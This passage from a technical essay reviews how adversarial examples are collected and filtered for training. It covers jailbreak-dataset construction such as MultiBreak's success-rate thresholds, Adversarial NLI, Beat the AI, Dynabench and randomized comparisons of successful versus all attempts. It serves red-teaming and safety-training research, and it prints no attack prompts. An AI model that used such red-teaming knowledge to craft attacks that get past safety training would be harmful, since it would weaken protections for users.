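| Rule for keeping an attack | Expected number kept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
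| Keep everything | 1,000 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Works on a single try | 139 | 3% | 11% | 43% | 43% |
| Works on both of two tries | 55 | 0.1% | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| Works at least once in ten tries | 453 | 8% | 27% | 43% | 22% |
| Works on 1 to 7 of eight tries | 419 | 7% | 24% | 45% | 23% |
| Works on 3 to 6 of eight tries | 176 | 0% | 1% | 51% | 48% |

Extra tries can make the mix much more balanced if one success is enough to keep an attack. In ReSI, Zheng and colleagues keep attacks that succeed on one to seven of eight tries, and GRPO has the same effect automatically with groups of eight. But a narrower band of two to five successes removes families A and B almost completely, even though it doesn't select for the strongest attacks. Xiong and colleagues cite the same band from mathematics training, where developers kept problems that a model answered correctly on two to five of eight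 tries. Measuring success rates doesn't protect coverage unless the developer chooses a range that includes low rates.

Most of the evidence on which range works best comes from mathematics and programming. A hard problem in those fields is one the model rarely gets right, so its counterpart in safety training is an attack that nearly always works. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and two universities, introduced dynamic sampling, which drops any problem whose replies are all right or all wrong and draws new problems until the batch is full. Adding it as the last of several changes raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

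Two further experiments support training on moderately difficult problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that models improved more from problems they could solve within a limited number of tries than from ones they kept failing. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained only on hard programming questions learned much more slowly because it was rarely rewarded. If the same holds for safety, a developer who uses reinforcement learning on only the most successful attacks is training on some of the least useful examples. Supervised training avoids this problem because the model learns from a safe reply that someone else supplies.

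Other results are less favourable to the middle of the range. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found in a small comparison that dynamic sampling held back improvement after about 75 training steps. *Beyond Variance* (2026) trained models on just two problems, one easy and one hard, and got better results than with the two problems whose outcomes varied most. But it also changed the training algorithm, and found that the method did not work without that change. A rare success on a hard problem and a rare failure on an easy one can both be informative, so there is reason to keep some attacks that the target model almost always resists.

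Selection may mainly reduce the computation needed for training. Sha and colleagues used a smaller model to estimate in advance which mathematics problems would produce mixed groups. Over 16 runs, this cut the share of useless groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with starting from no information. Final accuracy differed by only 0.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.2 to 3.5). Combined with dynamic sampling, their method reached the same average accuracy with 10.6% fewer generated replies, not counting those from the smaller model.

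Estimating success rates well takes more tries than developers usually make. Chakma and colleagues tried to identify problems that a model solves at most 10% of the time, and checked whether a second measurement would pick the same ones. With 8 to 16 tries per problem, the overlap between the two selections (the number of problems in both divided by the number in either) was only 0.63 to 0.73. They projected that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 tries. Most of the disagreement came from problems near the 10% cutoff, so a sharp threshold makes the noise worse.

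An estimated success rate of 50% can mean that a problem really does produce mixed results, or only that nobody knows how hard it is. Sha and colleagues account for this uncertainty by averaging the usefulness formula over all the success rates that are still plausible. For a group of eight, a problem with a known success rate of 50% scores 0.99, and one about which nothing is known scores 0.78. The selector therefore ranks the known problem higher, which saves computation but could also steer it away from unfamiliar material.

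Success rates change as the model learns, so the selection also needs updating. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) describes a method that re-estimates these rates throughout training and always picks the most informative problems. The chosen problems became harder as the model improved, and the full run used 10,695 distinct problems, compared with 11,962 without selection. Selection narrowed the data only slightly in this case because problems that were too hard early on could be chosen later. If a developer instead deletes attacks from a saved dataset, they can't be selected later in training.

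Measuring success on several target models makes the selection less dependent on the quirks of any one model. *MultiBreak* (2026) builds a jailbreak dataset by averaging success rates over several target models and several judges. It accepts attacks above a threshold, rewrites those with uncertain results and discards the rest. This method still excludes attacks that all the chosen models reliably resist.

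## Adversarial NLI and overfitting to one model family

Attacks that beat one model may be less useful for training or testing another. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of about 169,000 examples, built over three rounds, that can be used to study this problem. The examples have nothing to do with safety, but the effects of filtering are easier to see in them than in jailbreaks because there are only three possible answers (the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open), and other people can check them.

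### Collecting the examples

A crowdworker received a passage, called the context, and one of the three labels. The worker had to write a statement that fitted the label but the target model would misclassify. In an invented example, the context says that a museum opened in 1962 and first closed in 2004, and the label is "entails". The worker might write that the museum stayed open for more than forty years, hoping the model would fail at the subtraction.

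The worker then saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was wrong, the worker explained what might have caused the error, and the task ended. If the model was right, the worker tried again, with a limit of 5 tries in the first round and 10 in later rounds. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and workers earned a bonus for each error that other people confirmed.

Two other people checked every example that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer's label, the example counted as a confirmed model error. If they split, a third person decided. When the checkers agreed on a different label, it replaced the writer's, and the example could go only into the training set. Nie and colleagues discarded examples on which the checkers reached no agreement.

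After each round, the researchers trained a new target model on the enlarged data. The first target was BERT-Large, trained on two ordinary NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second round they switched to RoBERTa-Large, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining. They also added a third ordinary dataset, FEVER, and the data from round 1 to the training data. For the third round they used RoBERTa again, trained with the data from round 2 added.

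In the second and third rounds, the target was a group of RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seeds. Each attempt was tested on one of them, picked at random, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. Rounds 1 and 2 took their contexts from Wikipedia, and round 3 added news, fiction, how-to guides, and transcripts of trials and debates.

| Round | Target model | Model disagreed with the writer | Confirmed errors | Share of disagreements confirmed | Average tries |
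|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 6.4 |
| All | | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% | 5.7 |

Overall, the target model's answer differed from the writer's label on 18.54% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed only 9.52% as model errors. The unconfirmed half is probably a mixture. In some, the writer chose the wrong label and the model was right. With three labels, the writer and the model can also both be wrong. Other examples are ambiguous enough for careful readers to disagree, and a few may be real model errors that the checkers misjudged.

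The share of disagreements that the checkers confirmed fell from 62% to 49% with the stronger target. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of examples to 8%, while unconfirmed ones fell only from about 11% to 9%. A better model makes fewer real mistakes, but the people writing the examples still make some of their own. A developer who kept every apparent success without checking it would therefore collect a larger share of doubtful examples as the target improved.

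### A filtered test and a mostly unfiltered training set

Nie and colleagues applied the strict filter only to the development and test sets, which contain only confirmed errors. The training set also includes examples that the target model got right, whose labels nobody checked. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the target answered about 85% of the 162,865 training examples correctly and that only about 6% are confirmed errors.

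Replacing part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with an equal amount of Adversarial NLI raised its accuracy on the round 2 development set from 26.1% to 42.9% and changed its scores on the ordinary tests by half a point or less. This is weaker evidence that successful attacks make good training data than it may appear, because most of the added examples were failed attempts and the mixture still contained a large amount of ordinary data.

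A smaller comparison supports filtering more strongly. Nie and colleagues trained models on equal-sized samples of confirmed errors and unverified examples, and found the confirmed errors much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. However, the development and test sets for those rounds consist entirely of confirmed errors, which favors training data of the same kind.

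### How the target model affects the scores

The table below shows percent accuracy on each round's test set and on MultiNLI, an ordinary test. Guessing would score about 33%. "Ordinary data" means SNLI and MultiNLI, plus FEVER in rows marked with an asterisk.

| Model and training data | Round 1 (target: BERT) | Round 2 (target: RoBERTa) | Round 3 (target: RoBERTa) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
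| BERT, ordinary data (round 1 target) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1* (round 2 target) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2* (round 3 target) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| BERT, all rounds* | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa, all rounds* | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
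| XLNet, all rounds* | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT scores zero on round 1 because the test set contains only examples that fooled it, while RoBERTa, with the same training data, scores 47.6%. On round 2, which targeted RoBERTa instead, the target model scores 19.3%, well below chance, while a BERT model that also trained on round 1 scores 32.6%.

That comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the RoBERTa target had also trained on FEVER. The first two rows are better matched, since both models trained on the same data. RoBERTa is four points better than BERT on MultiNLI but 3.5 points worse on round 2 and 6.7 points worse on round 3. With about 1,000 test examples per round, the 3.5-point gap could be chance, but the 6.7-point gap is very unlikely to be.

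Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses of a whole class of models rather than of one copy. The second row supports this conclusion. The version of RoBERTa in that row was never a target and was not trained on FEVER or any adversarial data, yet it scored far below chance, which is one third, on both of RoBERTa's rounds. A score of 22% means that it tends to choose the same wrong answers as the targets did.

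Training on all three rounds reduced the problem but did not remove it. RoBERTa then beat BERT by 16 points on the round 1 test but by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, where XLNet, a model with a different design, beat them both. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that more examples alone could not fix RoBERTa's weaknesses. They suggested that the three models' weaknesses might differ because the models were pretrained on different texts. If so, two models with the same architecture can still count as different families for filtering.

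### How the examples changed between rounds

If a target model learns to resist one kind of attack, that kind should become rarer in the next round. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) looked for such changes. A linguist spent several hundred hours labeling all 3,200 development examples by the reasoning they required. A second linguist labeled 200 of them, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about the main categories.

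Numerical reasoning, such as working out ages from dates, appeared in 40.8% of examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. The drop may reflect a change in the source texts rather than a target model learning arithmetic and forcing the workers to try something else. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and round 3 added other kinds of text. Across all rounds, numerical reasoning appeared in 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples, compared with 10.5% of those from how-to guides and 3.5% of those from fiction.

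Rounds 1 and 2 supplied 2,000 of the 2,200 Wikipedia examples, so for the overall figure to be 39.7%, about 40% of the Wikipedia examples in round 3 must also have involved numbers, as high a share as in round 1. The new texts therefore account for nearly all of the fall, and there is little sign that the target's training made numerical attacks rarer.

The evidence of a real shift is better for what Williams and colleagues call basic inferences, which include negation, comparison, idioms and words with related meanings. Their share rose from 31.4% to 41.2% between the first two rounds, which both used only Wikipedia, and the increase is too large to be chance. It could reflect the extra training data or the simultaneous switch from BERT to RoBERTa. The further rise to 50.2% in round 3 is harder to interpret, because basic inferences were more common in the new texts.

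Williams and colleagues also measured how strongly different models' predictions correlated. The correlation was 0.70 between the RoBERTa models from rounds 2 and 3, and also between BERT and its close relative ALBERT. But BERT's predictions were much less similar to those of a smaller model derived directly from it. That smaller model correlated at more than 0.5 with four models from outside the BERT family. A common origin therefore only roughly predicts which models will make the same mistakes.

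### Filtering one test with 18 models

Adversarial NLI had only two types of target, too few to measure how much the choice of target matters. Phang and colleagues filtered test sets with 18 models, which allows a better comparison. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model.

The models' ranking depended on which one had done the filtering. Some of this variation is noise. When the strongest models filtered the two NLI datasets, every model scored between roughly 35% and 45%, so a few examples could change the order. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

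When the filtering model and the tested model came from the same pretrained base, nearly every tested model ranked several places lower than on the full test, and none ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain these drops. Phang and colleagues trained the tested models separately from the filtering models, so the penalty must come largely from the shared base. Similarly, a developer that compares its own chatbot with a rival's, using attacks selected for beating its own, will probably make its own look worse than it is.

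They also ran a smaller check on Adversarial NLI, using models trained only on ordinary data. In round 1, about half the models scored near chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, most scored near chance, the largest versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. Williams and colleagues cite a similar result for GPT-3, a much larger model of a different type, which did little better than chance in 2020.

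Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Dynabench*, which describes a platform for this kind of data collection, that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically across models, so dependence on the target was not necessarily a big problem yet. The two views are compatible because the later rounds were hard for nearly every model of the time, and models from the target's own family lost several more points. All of these scores are from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how current models would do on the same examples.

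### Training on another model's failures

A dataset can be an unfair test for one family and still be useful for training another. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Beat the AI* using reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. They used the same process to collect 10,000 training questions against each of three targets: BERT, RoBERTa and an older, weaker model called BiDAF. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they filtered even the training data by success, keeping only the questions that the target got wrong.

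They first checked how many failures were peculiar to one trained copy. They retrained each target on the same data with a different random start, then tested it on the questions the original had failed. The original BERT had answered none of its questions exactly right, but the retrained copies got 19.7% right on average. The figures were 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF. Changing only the random start therefore removed between a tenth and a fifth of the failures. Most remained, and the retrained BERT copies still scored far below the 82.7% of ordinary questions that BERT got exactly right.

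Next, they trained new models on each dataset. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, with each answer scored from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlap with the correct answer. SQuAD is the ordinary dataset that all three target models were trained on, and Natural Questions is another dataset that people wrote without a target model.

| RoBERTa's training data (10,000 questions each) | SQuAD | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
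|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Questions that beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions that beat BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Questions that beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on any of the three filtered datasets nearly doubled RoBERTa's score on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa. The dataset collected against BiDAF worked almost as well on those questions as the one collected against RoBERTa, and better on every other test. Attacks inherited from an older model may therefore still be useful for training a newer one. The result also suggests that a strong target can make the filter too narrow. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa only 44% of the time, so filtering with BiDAF kept more of the ordinary questions.

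Most of the disadvantage disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set. RoBERTa then scored between 86 and 87 on ordinary questions with any of the filtered datasets. On questions RoBERTa had previously failed, the dataset built from its own failures now gave the best result, 45.9 compared with 42.4 for the one built from BiDAF's. Selecting failures of the model being trained seems to have some extra value, but only when they are combined with enough ordinary data.

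BiDAF itself learned very little from any of the filtered sets. It scored 54 on ordinary questions after training on 10,000 ordinary examples, but only about 20 after training on the same number of filtered ones. A developer who reuses attacks found on a large model to train a much smaller one could run into the same problem.

A slight family effect remained even when the models trained on all the data together. RoBERTa scored about three points higher than BERT on the questions collected against BiDAF and on those collected against BERT, but 1.5 points lower on those collected against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues suggested that each class of model might have its own weaknesses.

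Research on active learning gives more reason for caution. In active learning, a model chooses which unlabeled examples people should label next, usually the ones it is least certain about. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes a 2009 survey by Settles, who warned that such a training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it".

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested that warning by having one model choose training examples for a different one. Their experiments covered three kinds of text classifier and four datasets. When a model chose its own training examples, it beat random selection in 60.9% of comparisons. When a different model chose them, the figure was 37.5%, so random examples were usually at least as good.

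The losses were mostly small. For example, a movie review classifier reached 67.2% accuracy with random examples, 67.0% with examples it selected itself, and 65.1% and 65.8% with examples selected by the two other models. On another task, finding the names of people, places and organizations in text, Lowell and colleagues saw consistent gains over random selection even when a different model had selected the examples. So how well selected data transfer depends on the task as well as the models.

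These results conflict less with those of Bartolo and colleagues than they appear to. Lowell and colleagues tested only on ordinary examples, and RoBERTa's score on SQuAD also fell whenever filtered questions replaced ordinary ones. RoBERTa's large gains came mainly on difficult questions, which the active learning experiments did not test separately. The selection rules also differ. Selecting examples by a model's uncertainty, rather than by its failures, would miss those it gets confidently wrong.

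For safety training, this likely means that a later model from another family can learn a good deal from the target model's failures but needs ordinary examples alongside them.

### Dynabench

Dynabench put this method of collecting data on a public website. Its first four tasks were NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Visitors could try to fool a model, see its probabilities straight away and look at which words had influenced it. They could also explain why they thought an example had worked. Other people then checked the examples.

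Kiela and colleagues also used the platform to begin a fourth round of Adversarial NLI with two target models of different architectures, partly to correct the dataset's tendency to fit one model too closely. The benefit of a second target depends on the rule for keeping examples. If an example must fool both models, the dataset contains only weaknesses they share. Those weaknesses are more likely to affect a third model, but the filter removes even more examples. If fooling either model is enough, the dataset is broader and includes weaknesses peculiar to each.

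Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that this solution is limited, because no group of current models can include future ones. They argued that a varied group is a reasonable substitute if its members are fairly good at the task, but said they had no guarantee of this. They also warned that people might concentrate on one weakness at a time, so that models would forget what they had learned in earlier rounds. They therefore recommended testing on all previous rounds and on good ordinary tests, and training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data.

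*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the platform with a service that runs uploaded models in the cloud, where people can also interact with them directly. Because the platform holds the models and not just their scores, it can test old models on new data. *Dynatask* (2022) added a framework that made it easier for other researchers to set up their own tasks.

The hate speech project is the closest of the four to safety training. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired and trained 20 annotators, who produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. The target was always RoBERTa, trained first on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets and retrained after each round on a mixture of old and new data. The share of entries that fooled it fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three rounds.

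Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, rose from 60% for the first target model to 95% for the last. After one round of new data, the model's accuracy on harmless cases fell to 67%, while its accuracy on hateful cases was 91%. The new entries from round 1 were 65% hateful, which may have made the model too quick to label text hateful. Later rounds had nearly equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries, and the final model classified 95% of hateful cases and 93% of harmless ones correctly.

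This success doesn't show that filtering for successful attacks works, because Vidgen and colleagues also kept the entries that failed to fool the target. Half of the entries in rounds 2 to 4 were versions of other entries, edited just enough to turn hateful text into harmless text or the reverse. The annotators wrote these edits without feedback from the model. The HateCheck result also needs some caution, since the annotators in round 2 had received advice about model weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests.

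The project did show how rewarding success can narrow the data. In round 2, some annotators reused the same sentence and changed only the name of the targeted group, partly to cover more groups and partly to fool the model as often as possible. A model easily learns such sentences once it has seen many of them, so Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. They also said they would like to try target models other than RoBERTa, since their experiment could not measure how much the data depended on it.

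In the conference talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) listed further Dynabench datasets, including one on hate expressed through emoji and one of questions about images. The talk ended with plans for Dynabench to work with MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and with DataPerf, a project for benchmarking datasets.

The talk also described a language model assistant that suggested questions to people trying to fool another model. In ordinary collection, 0.63% of questions led to confirmed model errors. With the best version of the assistant, 6.08% did, and the work took less time. The assistant had learned from earlier adversarial examples, so the weaknesses of past target models could influence new data before anyone applied a filter.

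## Controlled comparisons of successful attempts, all attempts and ordinary data

Most comparisons between adversarial and ordinary data change two things at once. Dinan and colleagues, for example, asked workers to beat a classifier and kept only the offensive messages that did. Their adversarial data could differ from ordinary data because people write differently when they are trying to fool a model, or because the failed attempts are missing. The success filter explains only the second difference. In introducing Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues thought it less clear that such data were useful for training in general. They suggested that part of the value came from giving writers a partner, which is a better incentive to do good work. That benefit would come from the adversarial process, whether or not the attempts succeeded.

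Measuring the effect of the filter separately from the effect of trying to fool a model requires three training sets: successful attempts, a random sample of all attempts, and ordinary examples. Comparing models trained on the first two sets measures the former, and comparing models trained on the last two measures the latter.

### A randomized experiment on question answering

Kaushik and colleagues built all three sets. They took 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and randomly assigned workers to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool the slightly stronger language model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. In all, 741 people wrote questions, five per passage, and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers scored the models' answers by word overlap (F1), as in *Beat the AI*, and counted a question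 as fooling the model if the model's answer scored below 40.

For each model, the researchers then built three training sets from the passages that had produced at least one fooling question. For example, if three of a passage's five adversarial questions had fooled BERT, those three went into the fooling set, three drawn at random from the same five went into the random set, and three from the group without a model went into the standard set. The sets therefore matched in size and in the passages they covered. Each BERT set had about 11,300 training questions and each ELECTRA set about 14,600.

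The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on each of the BERT sets, averaged over ten runs. The original development set is a held-out part of the ordinary dataset used to train the target models. The last column is the average of the published scores on 12 other question-answering datasets, covering material such as news, trivia, biomedical papers and school textbooks.

| RoBERTa's training data | Fooling questions | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions | Original development set | 12 other datasets |
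|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling questions only | 71.2 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| Random draw of adversarial questions | 69.8 | 85.3 | 87.8 | 64.9 | 55.6 |
| Standard questions | 65.3 | 83.6 | 88.9 | 62.8 | 57.5 |

Training RoBERTa on the filtered set instead of the random draw raised its score by 1.4 points on fooling questions, but lowered it by 3 points on standard questions and almost 10 on the original development set. For BERT and ELECTRA, the random draw did at least as well as the filtered set on fooling questions.

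The three test sets from *Beat the AI* give a fairer measure of resistance to adversarial questions, because other people wrote them to fool other models. On the questions that had fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, training on the fooling set gave scores of 61.9, 42.5 and 32.2 respectively. Training on the random draw gave nearly the same scores (63.4, 43.6 and 31.6), and training on the standard set gave lower ones (55.0, 32.1 and 23.4). Training on adversarial questions clearly helped on these tests, but discarding the failed attempts did not improve the scores further.

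The random draw beat the fooling set on all 12 other datasets, and the standard set beat the fooling set on 11. The exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially and requires a lot of numerical reasoning. On average, the standard set beat the fooling set by 6.6 points, of which the filter accounts for 4.6 and adversarial writing for about 2.

These differences are larger than one might expect, because at least about two-thirds of the random draw should also have fooled BERT. The training passages averaged 3.3 fooling questions out of five. Replacing roughly a third of the successful attempts with failed ones was therefore enough to recover most of the loss. The standard questions were also nearly as hard for BERT as the random adversarial ones. It scored 49.1 on the standard questions in the test set and 45.2 on the random adversarial ones, compared with 80.5 on the original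 development set.

Kaushik and colleagues also added each set to the original 23,100 training questions, which is closer to how a chatbot developer adds new attacks to existing training data. RoBERTa then scored about 80 on the original development set whichever set they added. On the 12 other datasets, it averaged 59.1 when trained on the original data alone. Adding the fooling questions lowered that average to 55.8, a drop that a developer testing only on the original development set would have missed. Adding the random draw raised it to 60.3, and adding the standard questions raised it to 61.4.

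Filtering did less harm when ELECTRA was the target. Adding ELECTRA's fooling questions to the original data raised RoBERTa's average to 61.2, compared with 62.0 for the random draw and about 63 for the standard questions. In one exception to the overall pattern, ELECTRA trained only on the questions that had fooled it did slightly better than with the random draw on 10 of the 12 datasets. Scores varied a lot from run to run, so this could be noise, but a model could also gain something extra from training on its own failures.

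Kaushik and colleagues concluded that the adversarial process might matter more than success in fooling the model. The gains on adversarial tests fit that conclusion, since they came almost entirely from the process. But the losses on other datasets came more from keeping only the successful attempts, at least in the RoBERTa results.

### Question types and wrong answers

Because the researchers had assigned workers at random, they could attribute differences between the sets to how they collected the questions. Each of the BERT development sets had 1,130 questions. The number starting with "when" fell from 148 in the standard set to 103 in the random draw and 50 in the fooling set. Questions starting with "who" fell from 220 to 182 and 159, while those starting with "what" rose from 416 to 492 and 587. Questions about dates fell similarly in ELECTRA's sets.

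Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good at questions about dates and people, and that workers noticed and wrote fewer of them. The filter then removed many of the ones they did write, as the selection formula predicts. The models trained on the fooling set therefore saw few examples of two of the most common kinds of question.

The pattern is less clear for numerical questions. In samples of 100 questions, 7 of the standard ones required numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in the random draw and 11 in the fooling set. The ELECTRA samples had between 8 and 10 each. A few workers also wrote puzzles about the passage itself, such as asking for the number one less than the largest number in it, but the checkers threw out most of these. Kaushik and colleagues proposed asking people to edit existing questions in future, which would limit how much the new questions could differ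 from ordinary ones.

Wrong answers in the training data, rather than missing question types, could explain why the filter lowered performance. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions. The researchers discarded all of a writer's work if at least a fifth of that person's checked questions were wrong, but errors by other writers could remain. As with Adversarial NLI, some apparent successes would really be writers' mistakes, so the fooling set would contain more errors than the random draw.

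The overlap between the sets limits this effect. About two-thirds of the random draw also consisted of fooling questions, so if errors were spread evenly among fooling questions, they would be at most about 1.5 times as common in the fooling set as in the random draw. For example, if 10% of the random draw had wrong answers, up to 15% of the fooling set would. I doubt that this difference explains a 10-point drop on the original development set, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. A developer who filters without careful checking would get both problems anyway.

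### Trying to fool a model that rarely fails

A second randomized experiment avoided most of the label problem and didn't filter by success. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, collected 2,000 questions with a target model and 2,000 without, and had three other people check each one. The target was a version of ELECTRA already trained on earlier adversarial questions, and only 1.86% of the new adversarial questions (about 37 of 2,000) fooled it.

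The adversarial questions were still better training data. A model trained on them averaged 58.8 on the same 12 datasets, compared with 52.0 for one trained on the standard questions, and scored higher on all 12. Two datasets, SearchQA and DROP, accounted for more than 40% of the average gain, but the other ten still improved by nearly five points on average. The model also gained between 5.8 and 9.5 points on the three test sets from *Beat the AI*, and lost 0.7 on SQuAD. The 37 questions probably didn't cause all of these gains. People seem to write more useful questions when they try to fool a model, even if they nearly always fail.

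Higher success rates didn't improve the data further. In 15 other versions of the experiment, people trying to fool the same target could use an assistant that suggested questions, like the one in Kiela's talk, and between 2.3% and 9.5% of their questions succeeded. None of these datasets beat 58.8 on the 12 outside tests, and the two with the most successes scored 55.2 and 55.5. The suggestions also changed what people wrote, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the success rate.

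Bartolo and colleagues disagree with Kaushik and colleagues about whether adversarial questions make better training data than standard ones. In Kaushik and colleagues' earlier experiment, the standard set beat the random adversarial draw on 9 of the 12 datasets. Bartolo and colleagues note that their training sets were small, and that adversarial data seem to help most when there are few examples. They also checked every question and used a much stronger target. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. In both experiments, successful attempts weren't what made adversarial data useful.

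### Twenty rounds instead of one

Both of these experiments used a fixed target, but safety developers usually attack a model, retrain it and attack it again. Wallace and colleagues did this for 20 rounds. To keep the experiment affordable, they limited the task, natural language inference, to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or didn't.

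The experiment had three arms. In one, workers wrote statements without a model. In another, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same. In the third, the researchers retrained that model after every round on everything the arm had collected so far. Each arm produced 550 statements per round and 11,000 in total, and nobody could work in more than one arm.

Other workers labeled every statement without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a statement if three people agreed on its label or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did, whether or not the statement had fooled the target. This left 7,684 statements from the arm without a model, 7,102 from the fixed-target arm and 6,911 from the updated-target arm.

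For the main test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs, without using a model. Crowdworkers labeled these too, and the authors removed 21 ambiguous ones. People agreed with the correct label 93.2% of the time.

Standard data gave the best results over the first four rounds, but the gains from adding more soon leveled off. The adversarial arms kept improving and overtook it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-target arm reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which had an implied accuracy of about 79%. The fixed-target arm finished between them, and all three differences were statistically significant. Trying to fool a model therefore helped even when the target wasn't updated, and updating it helped more.

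Most of the updated-target arm's advantage carried over to another model, though some of it may have been specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the data from each arm, its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with fixed-target data and 85.8% with updated-target data. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with updated-target data than with standard data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa.

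The improvement didn't transfer to other texts. The researchers tested the final RoBERTa models on part of MultiNLI (MNLI) and on HANS, which checks whether a model wrongly assumes that a statement follows from a passage because the two share words. All three models did about as well as the original model had before it saw any of the new data. Over the 20 rounds, the models had learned more about those ten paragraphs but hadn't become measurably better at inference in general.

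This experiment is good evidence for adversarial writing and for repeatedly updating the target, but not for keeping only successful attempts. Workers fooled the updated target less often as it improved, while their success rate against the fixed target stayed roughly constant. The best training set therefore probably contained a smaller share of successful attempts than the set written against the fixed target. Its statements were also longer and more complex, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds. A developer who kept only the successes would have discarded more of this material with each round.

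### Fitting the experiments together

Differences in the amount of data per passage explain much of the apparent conflict between Kaushik and colleagues, who found that adversarial data generalize worse than ordinary data, and Wallace and colleagues, who found the opposite. Kaushik's question-answering experiment had about three training questions per passage and ran for one round. Wallace's NLI experiment ended with about 700 training statements per paragraph, and in its first four rounds ordinary data also worked better.

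A plausible explanation is that ordinary examples teach the common cases quickly and then become repetitive. Unusual examples are harder to learn from in small numbers, but there are many more kinds of them, so they stay useful for longer. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that easy synthetic mathematics problems stopped helping sooner than hard ones as the training set grew. Performance was best with problems of intermediate difficulty, and stronger models could learn from harder problems. This explanation doesn't fit the small adversarial sets in *Models in the Loop*, which beat standard data with only 2,000 examples.

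The tests differed too. Wallace and colleagues found gains on new statements about familiar paragraphs but none on other datasets, while Kaushik and colleagues found most of their losses on unfamiliar datasets. A developer who repeatedly attacks a model on a fixed list of forbidden topics is closer to the ten-paragraph experiment by Wallace and colleagues. The model may learn to handle those topics thoroughly without becoming any safer on others.

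None of this supports the success filter. Only Kaushik and colleagues compared successful attempts with an equal-sized sample of all attempts, and the successful attempts usually did worse as training data. Wallace and colleagues did not test a set containing only successes. Such a set might have caught up with the others after enough rounds, or its lack of ordinary cases might have mattered more as the target model improved.

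### Present language models

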